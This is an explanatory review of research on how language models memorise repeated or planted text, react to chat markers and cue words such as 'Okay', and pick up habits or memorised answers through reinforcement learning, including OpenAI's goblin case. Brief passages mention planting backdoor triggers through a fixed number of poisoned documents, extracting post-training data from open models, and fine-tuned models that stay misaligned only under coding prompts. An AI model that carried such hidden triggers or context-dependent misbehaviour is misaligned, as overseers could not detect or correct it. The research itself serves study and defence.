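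The overwriting account predicts this dilution. In the larger corpus, the copies are five times as far apart, so other text has five times as long to undo what the model learned from each. The account also predicts that timing matters. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained further 1-billion-weight models that saw the planted texts in only one part of training. The model that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the model that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw them throughout. The copies were equally close together in both cases, so the difference comes from the training that followed them.

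This seems to conflict with the finding that a near-constant number of documents is enough to plant a trigger, regardless of corpus size. But other text may interfere much more with a biography, which is written in ordinary words, than with a trigger that occurs nowhere else. Neither group tested this explanation.

At least for books, the planted text's frequency seems to have mattered more than how predictable it was beforehand. Wei and colleagues expected the models to memorise passages from popular books better, because other web pages are more likely to discuss those books. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one memorised passages from popular books only slightly better than those from obscure ones. Within a biography, some kinds of fact were easier to memorise than others, so a model could memorise one detail about a person but not another.

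### What repetition costs the model

Memorising repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated a small part of the training data so many times that it made up 10% of the training tokens. In the worst case, a model with 800 million weights performed only as well as one with 400 million.

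Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, studied how the damage from repetition depends on the number of repeats. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights and always devoted 10% of the tokens to repeated documents, which ranged from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated thousands of times. The loss on unseen text was highest at intermediate numbers of repeats, where it peaked at 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repetition.

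A small difference in loss can represent a large difference in compute. At the worst setting, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the compute, so 33% of its compute was wasted. If the repeated tokens had only been useless, the waste would have been closer to 10%. The repetition therefore also interfered with what the model learned from the other 90% of the tokens.

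Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a linear regression that sees only some of the features that determine the target. The unseen features act like noise. Noise in separate examples tends to cancel out, but copies of one example all have the same noise, so it adds up. For a simplified case, their formula reduces to

extra error = (m − d)/n + d × (n + r²m) / (n + rm)²

where m is the number of weights, n is the number of unique examples, and d is the number of repeated examples, each appearing r times. This assumes that the unique examples vary equally in every direction and that the repeated ones are perpendicular to each other. With 300 weights, 900 unique examples and room for 100 more, the results are:

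| How the remaining 100 places are filled | Extra error |
|---|---|
| 100 examples, once each | 0.306 |
| 25 examples, 4 times each | 0.338 |
| 10 examples, 10 times each | 0.343 |
| 4 examples, 25 times each | 0.340 |
| 1 example, 100 times | 0.335 |
| Left empty | 0.333 |

Repeating ten training examples ten times each harms a model more than repeating one example 100 times. The model can fit a single example using one direction in its weights, which does hardly any harm. Ten examples distort ten directions, and ten repetitions are enough for each distortion to matter. The model then performs worse than if the repeated examples had been removed and not replaced.

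In the language models, the worst number of repetitions fell as model size increased. It was about 1,400 for the smallest model, which had roughly 50,000 tokens of repeated text, and about 155 for the largest, which had 4.5 million. The fitted trend implies about 7 repetitions for a model with 8 billion weights and fewer than one for a model with 70 billion. Fewer than one repetition is impossible, so the trend must break down somewhere. Each setting was run only once, and the conversion to compute is based on six models.

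The damage to a model's general ability depends on how much of the training data is repeated. Wei and colleagues repeated some texts 256 times without any measurable loss of general ability, but their planted texts made up less than a thousandth of the corpus.

### Copied text that occurs only once

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, examined what models copy without any prompt, as well as when given the start of a training document. They generated 10,000 texts from each model and searched its full training corpus for matching spans. They used Comma, an English model with 7 billion weights, DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training that was mostly on Danish text, and OLMo 3 32B. They took the longest copied span in each output and, if it had at least 50 tokens, counted how often its first 50 tokens occurred in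 the corpus, and how often the whole span did:

| Model and corpus | Outputs with a copied span | First 50 tokens occur once | Whole span occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 18% | 50% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword (Danish) | 11.0% | 20% | 52% |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 0% | 1% |

Most of the copied text was standard material such as licences, code and, in Danish, formulaic notices from old newspapers. The first 50 tokens of the longest copied spans usually appeared several times in the training data, with a median of 25 copies for Comma, 4 for the Danish corpus and 18 for OLMo 3. But about a fifth of the longest spans from Comma and DFM Decoder began with text that occurred only once. At least one span of 50 tokens or more began with such text in 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, and in 5.1% of its outputs when the prompt was the start of a training document.

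The two ways of counting give very different results because a long span is less likely to recur in full than its opening. For example, a page can begin with a common licence and continue with text found nowhere else. A model that reproduces both has copied a span that occurs only once, even though its opening is common. The 50-token count is therefore the better guide to whether the model needed repetition to start copying.

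Text that occurs once in a corpus can still appear several times in training. Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, which is more than four passes on average. DFM Decoder was trained on about three passes of its Danish corpus. An exact search also misses near-duplicates, such as a template with one word changed. The single-copy spans therefore show that a model can copy text that has no exact duplicate in its corpus, but they don't show that it learned the text from one exposure.

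Single copies are nearly absent for OLMo 3 because few passages of any kind occur only once in Dolma 3, its training data. Barmina and colleagues found that copies in Dolma 3 are often near-duplicate documents that sit next to each other. Many of the spans that OLMo 3 copied were still fairly rare. In 30% of its unprompted outputs, at least one copied span of 50 tokens or more began with text that had fewer than 10 copies.

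### What deduplication removes and what it leaves

If repetition causes memorisation, removing duplicates from the training data should reduce it. Carlini and colleagues tested this on three models with 1.5 billion weights that an earlier study had trained on C4, a collection of web pages. One was trained on the original data, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without repeated strings of 50 tokens. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, removing repeated strings cut the share that the model reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2%.

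Deduplication stopped helping for passages with more than about 100 copies. Those with at least 408 copies in the original data were still the easiest to extract, even from models trained on deduplicated data. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication software missed some copies, because no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes catches every variant. When a passage has hundreds of copies, missing a few per cent can leave enough for the model to memorise it.

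The Pythia models in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* were trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, but more than four fifths of what the largest one memorised still had at least six copies in the data. Removing duplicate documents does not remove a passage that thousands of different documents share, and one fragment of Java documentation still occurred 18,963 times.

Deduplication can do little about recollected text, which has few exact copies. It can also miss information that recurs in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on biographies that GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased so that each appearance was worded differently, which a filter for identical strings would not catch. When the biographies appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases produced more personal details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies.

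## Chat markers and sentence templates that call up training data

Some strings recur throughout a training set because developers put them there. Before a chat model reads a message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers that show who wrote each message and where it ends. *DUET* (2026) prints the template of the small Qwen3 models. It has an opening marker, the word "user" and a line break, followed by the message and a closing marker. The opening marker then appears again, followed by the word "assistant" and a line break, and the model writes its answer from there. Templates vary between developers. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, one of five models compared in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), has only the ordinary words "User:" and "Assistant:".

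### Tokens that are new to a trained model

A special marker is usually a single reserved token. It hardly ever appears in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but it appears in every example of post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. Unlike a rare token, it is in every post-training batch, so Adam's large updates after a long absence can matter only at the start. Its influence has to come mainly from how often it appears and how reliably it distinguishes post-training examples from the rest of the training text, which it does almost without error.

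At the start of post-training, however, a marker can resemble a glitch token. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examined 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused in Gemma 3's vocabulary, and found that their embeddings had collapsed towards one another, which made them hard to learn. When fine-tuned on a symbolic reasoning task, Gemma 3 reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with unused tokens.

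New markers can also destabilise training. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose markers for assistant turns, reasoning and tool calls kept their random initial embeddings throughout pretraining. The smaller model, with 33 billion weights, learned the markers without trouble. The larger one, with 226 billion, had sudden spikes in its gradients, and some of its experts (sub-networks, of which each token uses only a few) died. Poolside attributes these problems to the mismatch between the new embeddings and those of ordinary tokens.

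Poolside fixed this in two stages. It first set each marker's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces that make up its name. It then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps, with the rest of the network frozen. Training was then stable, and the model made fewer formatting errors in tool calls from the start. Poolside does not give separate results for the two stages. The two models differed in more than size, so size may not explain why only one had the problem.

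*Token Distillation* (2025) cites several studies in which new tokens did worse with random starting embeddings than with better-informed ones, though it notes that averages of existing embeddings also need further training. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), which added Estonian tokens to Llama 3, the embeddings of rare tokens stayed close to their starting values, and weight decay pulled them towards zero. Chat markers avoid this problem because every post-training example contains them.

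### What a model writes in the user's place

A person normally writes the text that follows the marker for a user's turn. If nobody supplies a message, the model writes one, and its output shows what kind of text it associates with the marker. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this to measure how closely the output resembles a model's post-training data. They needed models whose post-training data is public, so they chose OLMo 2 to study supervised fine-tuning and Open-Reasoner-Zero to study reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

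For OLMo 2 13B, they generated a million texts and compared each with the 939,000 examples in the supervised fine-tuning set. They first tried string matching on 100,000 of these outputs, using

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text)

Hardly any outputs reached a string similarity of 0.9, a threshold that Google had used for its Gemini models. But this measure penalises trivial changes. One output scored only 0.70, although it reproduced a multiple-choice question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 with the same correct answer and different wrong ones.

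Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their lists, which is 1 for identical texts. They counted an output as memorised if it scored above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples. The question about 12³ scored 0.986.

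Far more outputs counted as memorised by this standard. The paper shows the rates in histograms and gives no percentage, but it estimates that string matching undercounted memorisation by a factor of at least ten. That factor depends on the threshold chosen for each measure, and the two measures' scales are not equivalent. The looser measure also counts less certain cases. One output describes Emily, who was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, she is 55 inches tall and has a sister. The model may have altered this example or learned from several similar ones.

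The marker's average effect was modest. Across 1,000 outputs of each kind, the closest training example scored an average of 0.892 when the model started from the user marker and 0.857 when it started from only the token that begins any text. Both averages are below the threshold, so the typical output was not a near-copy.

Some training examples were much easier to recover than others. The easier ones tended to have similar texts in earlier stages of training, or several versions in the fine-tuning set, which fits the evidence on repetition. Earlier exposure may also explain why the model could produce the questions, since supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict only the answer.

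Barbero and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call speculative. If Q is the question and A the answer, one gradient step on the answer changes the log-probability of the question by about

learning rate × (∇ log P(A | Q) · ∇ log P(Q))

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. As with the alignment that Eichin and colleagues measured for repeated texts, a positive product means that learning the answer also makes the question more probable.

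Open-Reasoner-Zero is a stranger case, because its reinforcement learning did not train it to predict questions. Its template describes a conversation in plain language instead of using special tokens. Barbero and colleagues found several training questions word for word among 100,000 outputs, including a polynomial division with every coefficient correct. The model was built on Qwen 2.5, whose pretraining data could have contained the same questions. However, many of the training questions became more probable during reinforcement learning, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Encoding one of those questions takes about 20 fewer bits with the trained model than with the base model, although part of that reduction could come from learning what kind of question follows the template.

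The generated texts were also useful as training data. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 930,000 of them, after filtering, scored close to one trained on the original set on most benchmarks. It was clearly worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50% compared with 66%. The outputs therefore covered much of what a model learns from the fine-tuning set, but new examples of the same kinds could have done that too.

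### "Okay" and a line break

A marker can also determine how a model works on a problem. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag before they answer. In their non-reasoning mode, the template inserts an empty pair of tags followed by a blank line, and the model answers directly.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Think*, found that in Qwen3-8B the switch depends largely on the word "Okay", with which the model usually begins its reasoning. They varied the opening of the answer and measured accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME) and science questions (GPQA). They also counted how often the model wrote "wait", a sign that it was checking its own work:

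| Opening of the answer | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | "Wait" on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% | 81,367 |
| "Okay" without the opening tag | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% | 80,272 |
| "Okay" after an invented tag | 94.0% | 72.7% | 56.6% | 81,075 |
| Non-reasoning opening, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 33,724 |
| Non-reasoning mode | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 2,082 |

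The word "Okay" was enough to start the reasoning without the official tag. When "Okay" followed the non-reasoning opening, the two cues conflicted, and the results fell between those each cue produced alone.

The evidence about the line break is weaker. In non-reasoning mode, the line break after the closing tag received 5.3 times the average attention of the other prompt tokens. In reasoning mode, "Okay" received 3.2 times the average. But none of these settings removed only the line break and kept the closing tag, so the tag itself might be partly responsible. High attention to a token also does not prove that the token causes the behaviour.

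Yang and colleagues traced the cue to the training data. Developers often train new models on reasoning written by older ones, which tends to start with "Okay", so the new models learn to start the same way. They also tested DASD-4B-Thinking, a model whose training texts begin with "We need", and found that its attention concentrated on "We". Adding an invented tag and then "We" after the non-reasoning opening raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 82.4% to 88.8%. In Qwen3-8B, the same cue left accuracy at 82.2%, about the same as without reasoning, while "Okay" raised it to 92.3%. The word's meaning therefore seems to matter less than its position in the training examples.

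Models may also depend on formatting within their answers. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) prevented two instruction-tuned models from using commas, the word "the" or bullet points, one at a time, and had GPT-4o judge their answers to 80 varied questions. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers became about 40% less comprehensive on average. The paper attributes this to reliance on fixed answer formats, and points out that Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing on mathematics, where its answers are short. But writing without "the" is hard in any format, so the loss may not all come from the format.

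### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A template can also consist of grammar alone. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. Both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" fit this pattern. A model answered "France" to both, which suggests it had linked the pattern to questions about countries.

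To study the effect under controlled conditions, they built a dataset of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts. Each of 17 relations, such as a place and its country or a book and its author, had a single syntactic template. The wording was always vague, so that it would not reveal the subject. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on the data and then changed the wording, or used the template of an unrelated relation. These are the results for the instruction-tuned model with 13 billion weights:

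| Wording | Example, from the template for countries | Accuracy, own template | Accuracy, another relation's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93% | 56% |
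| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | "a fundamental association exists between" | 84% | 50% |

With the training wording, switching to another relation's template lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points across the three model sizes. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a spurious link between grammar and subject.

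The table does not support grammar as the main cue, though. Accuracy fell to 13% with random words, which keep the grammar but destroy the meaning, and it never exceeded 28% for nonsense wording in any model fine-tuned on this dataset. Accuracy stayed at 84% with the paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, although it was only 53% in the smallest model. The antonyms are not a clear test, since to "lack a detachment" is to be connected. The Paris question therefore shows a possible result, not a typical one. Zewe writes in an MIT News article about the research that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, but these figures do not show that.

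The drop between templates has another possible explanation. The wording was vague, so only the template indicated which relation the model should complete. Catalonia is associated with Spain, but also with the word "province". When the researchers put Catalonia in the template that asks what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province" and they marked it wrong. In this dataset, the template works more like an instruction than an irrelevant cue.

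Shaib and colleagues also tested models on real instruction data, though OLMo 2 7B was the only one they could confirm had trained on it. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, it scored 85% with reworded versions of templates it had answered correctly in their original wording, and 48% with reworded versions of those it had answered incorrectly. But a model that fails on a template will probably also do badly when someone replaces a few words with synonyms, so a gap would appear even if grammar had no link to the subject.

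### Whether an intended marker can be spurious

Developers add chat markers to change what a model writes, and for that purpose the markers are core features rather than spurious ones. For example, the marker for an assistant's turn determines that an answer should come next. Poolside also deliberately made its opening reasoning tag a reliable signal by leaving examples with empty reasoning out of supervised fine-tuning.

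Whether a feature is spurious depends on the target, and a marker can become associated with more than its designers intended. OLMo 2's user marker, for example, also appears with the particular exam questions in its fine-tuning set, which have no bearing on what the next user will ask. The word "Okay" was an accident of style that came to trigger a change in model behaviour. Spacing can also matter. Poolside warns that a missing line break or an extra space that departs from the training template can noticeably lower a model's performance.

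One can test for an unintended association by putting it in conflict with the intended signal. Adding "Okay" after the non-reasoning opening, for example, raised accuracy on AIME from 21.3% to 55.3%, so the word partly overrode the official setting.

### Telling conditioning from recall

A shortcut of this kind can work without involving any particular training example. "Okay" helps Qwen3-8B solve new problems, so it calls up a way of working rather than a stored text. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes another cue that calls up a general tendency. OpenAI models that had become generally misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code were trained further on harmless conversations. The bad behaviour declined in ordinary tests but persisted when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was about coding.

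A marker that appears in every example cannot identify a particular one. Picking one of 939,000 examples takes about 20 bits, and the user marker supplies none of them. When OLMo 2 reproduces a particular question, the marker has only narrowed the output to text like its post-training data. The model then samples the first few words at random, and these can cue the rest.

Details that the task does not require are better evidence of recall. In the question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, the training example's solution had lost its exponents, so that 6⁴ became "64", and parts of the fractions were on a separate line. The model's output has the same faults, including a stray "432 12 x" at the end, which a model solving the problem afresh would be unlikely to produce.

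To estimate how much of the output is recall, researchers would need to compare it with similar questions held back from training. Cooper and colleagues made a similar comparison using Wikipedia passages written after the training cutoff. Barbero and colleagues' main results have no such control, so it is unclear how many of their matches depend on particular training examples.

*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a test that retrains a model on 57 correct additions and holds back 24 others. If the model improves only on the 57, it has learned those answers rather than arithmetic. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched a model family's public post-training data for the additions used in its own test. It found 76 of the two-digit additions, one of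 the four-digit ones and none of the six-digit ones, so the model could have recalled many of the short sums from post-training but hardly any of the long ones. The search did not cover pretraining, so the study also compared the model's performance on each sum with its performance on others that have the same result and carrying pattern. A model that has memorised a sum should do better on it than on the others, whereas one that can add should do equally well on all of them.

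## A word and a memorised answer amplified by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives a model no text to imitate. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, an answer's advantage determines the direction and size of this push:

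advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is correct. If the correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others 0, its advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. The reward applies to the answer as a whole, so every token in the correct answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a pointless remark.

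This credit cancels out over many answers if the remark is equally common in good and bad ones. But if answers containing it score slightly better on average, the model writes it more often, which gives training more occurrences to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified update rule in which such advantages compound. If each step raises the odds of a word by 1%, 300 steps raise them about twentyfold.

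### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a word that spread in this way. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

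Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response across all other styles. According to OpenAI figures reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 453% in Cynical, but hardly changed in Professional and Efficient.

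The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with either word.

Answers with goblins may have earned more reward because they were more playful in other ways, so this comparison does not show whether the words themselves raised the reward. Swapping the creature for another word in an otherwise identical answer would separate the two effects. The difference hardly matters for the model's habits, because training also reinforces words that merely accompany a rewarded style.

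OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. This would happen if training had raised the word's logit by a similar amount in every context. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies a small probability by about 2.7, whether it starts at 1% or 0.01%. The increase in ChatGPT itself was less even, perhaps because instructions to be professional or efficient discourage metaphors of any kind.

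The habit could also spread when developers use some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, because the model trained on them learns to imitate the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained without the reused answers, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the increase.

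OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins.

In the goblin case, a rarely used word became more common because it was associated with a reward, and the reused answers could then make it more common still. OpenAI gives no evidence that the word's rarity helped it spread, although rarity probably made the habit easier to notice.

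The model put goblins into new metaphors on unrelated subjects, and the habit extended to several other creatures, so it had not memorised a particular example. Removing any one rewarded answer from training would probably have made no visible difference.

### Why an improbable token gets a larger push

Reinforcement learning does give improbable tokens a larger gradient each time they occur. The gradient on the logits is the same as in ordinary next-token training, multiplied by the answer's advantage A. When the model writes a token with probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is therefore A × (1 − p).

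Suppose only two tokens can come next, "so" with a probability of 0.99 and "goblin" with a probability of 0.01. The answer has an advantage of 1, and the update changes the logits directly with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Token the model writes | Push on its logit | Push on the other logit | Its probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.01 | −0.01 | 99% → 99.002% |
| "goblin" | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1% → 1.22% |

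The push is 99 times as large when the model writes "goblin", but the model writes "so" 99 times as often. The pushes therefore cancel out if both words appear in equally good answers. A large gradient doesn't make an improbable word more common in the long run unless answers containing it earn higher rewards. But it does make training less steady, because a single lucky answer can change the model considerably.

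These large gradients also affect other tokens, because tokens share most of the same weights. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that in a well-behaved network, the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. They then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of the most probable tokens more than updating only the most probable tokens did. An ordinary update should make every token in an answer with a positive advantage more probable, but it did so for slightly fewer than half of those with probabilities above 0.75.

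They measured these changes with plain SGD, but Adam would not remove the imbalance within a batch either, because it rescales only the combined gradient.

Yang and colleagues tested two remedies. The first multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α). With α = 0.3, the value they used for the puzzles, this reduces the ratio between the two pushes in the example from 99 to about 70. The second updates the improbable tokens first and the probable ones afterwards, so that the second update can correct damage from the first. On the puzzles, the first remedy improved the performance of a model with 3 billion weights by 35.9% over ordinary GRPO, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On mathematics, each raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Training collapsed when the probable tokens were updated first, which supports the explanation that the improbable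 tokens had been disturbing the others.

In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) target a much smaller group of tokens. They call a token spurious if it contributes almost nothing to a correct answer but receives a large positive update. Here "spurious" describes undeserved credit within one answer, rather than a correlation across the training data. Since contribution is hard to measure directly, they look for tokens with a probability below 0.002 in correct answers. They ignore the gradients from the 75% of these tokens that occurred where the model was most certain about the next token, because an improbable token there is more likely to be a mistake than useful exploration.

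This removes less than about 0.01% of all tokens. The table compares average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with that of the best of three other methods. The first comparison samples directly from the model's probabilities. The second uses settings that make improbable tokens less likely to appear:

| Qwen3 model | Direct sampling, best other method → STAPO | Cautious sampling, best other method → STAPO |
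|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 31.1% → 36.9% | 34.7% → 36.7% |
| 8 billion weights | 57.6% → 61.0% | 58.0% → 60.2% |
| 14 billion weights | 61.5% → 67.8% | 66.7% → 67.8% |

The advantage shrinks under cautious sampling, especially for the largest model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model writing fewer stray tokens, which cautious sampling can partly achieve without changing the training.

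Ignoring every improbable token in correct answers made the results worse, because the model stopped trying alternatives. Ignoring only the improbable tokens that occurred where the model was uncertain also made them worse. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) likewise proposes filtering out improbable tokens presumed to be noise and protecting the rest.

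The problem also occurs in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate existing text. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* attributes most of the loss of earlier knowledge during this training to tokens that the original model assigned low probability. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that surprising words spread most readily to unrelated contexts.

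### Rewards without information

Reinforcement learning can also raise the probability of an answer that a model memorised earlier. The evidence began with an odd result in Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose with all of them:

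| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the knowledge or skills behind its better score. Shao and colleagues pointed to a behaviour they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained such code, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with meaningless rewards, the share containing code rose to about 90% or more.

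The shift to code is too small to explain the whole gain. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for answers without it, using code in every answer would have raised the total to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, whereas training with random rewards gained 21.4 points. Either the answers must also have improved in some other way, or code must have helped more on the problems where the model had not used it before.

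The gains were mostly absent in Llama and OLMo models. They were also much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. Rewards based on something other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, whereas random rewards raised its score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

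Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining, a problem known as contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the model could write the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
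| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that it had memorised much of MATH-500.

To test whether contamination also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which Qwen could not have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance on them, rewarding answers at random made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. However, the new problems require long calculations with decimals, whereas MATH-500 contains varied word problems, so random rewards might strengthen a habit that helps on MATH-500 but not on the new problems.

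Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues put the questions in its official chat template, because the base model had not learned to use that format. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the template.

### Tracing the memorised answers through the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B for evidence that meaningless rewards activate memorised answers. They first measured perplexity after 0, 50, 100 and 150 steps of training that rewarded wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answer fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose, so the questions must have become harder for the model to predict. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, which Qwen had not memorised,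 the answers remained hard to predict.

A fall in answer perplexity is a more specific sign of memorisation than a rise in prompt perplexity. Yan and colleagues attribute the rise in prompt perplexity to the memorisation shortcut, but it also occurred in models that had memorised nothing. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its answers rather than its questions, so we should expect the model to get somewhat worse at predicting questions.

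To locate the shortcut, they copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the improved accuracy this restored. The effect was strong up to layers 18–20 of the model's 28 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each position separately, rather than from attention. They concluded that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt the model's internal representation to it.

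In one attempt at a MATH-500 question, the model correctly answered "4". A signal appeared at layer 19, and the answer emerged strongly at layer 23. In another attempt, the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model wrote "3", although layers 23–25 still favoured "4". The model apparently still held the answer but failed to retrieve it.

Next, Yan and colleagues restored the original feed-forward weights in some layers of the trained model. They tested this on questions that the model had answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards:

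| Layers with original weights | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% | 70% |
| 18–20 | 86% | 72% | 70% |
| 21–22 | 92% | 78% | 70% |

Restoring layers 18–20 hurt performance most on the two benchmarks that Yan and colleagues treat as contaminated, and did not hurt it on the clean one. But the original model, which had supposedly failed all these questions, scored 78% on the MATH-500 group in this test. It must already have been able to solve many of them, and a model need not have memorised a question to go from answering it wrongly to answering it correctly. MinervaMath is also a doubtful example of contamination, because Qwen could complete hardly any of its questions in the test by Wu and colleagues.

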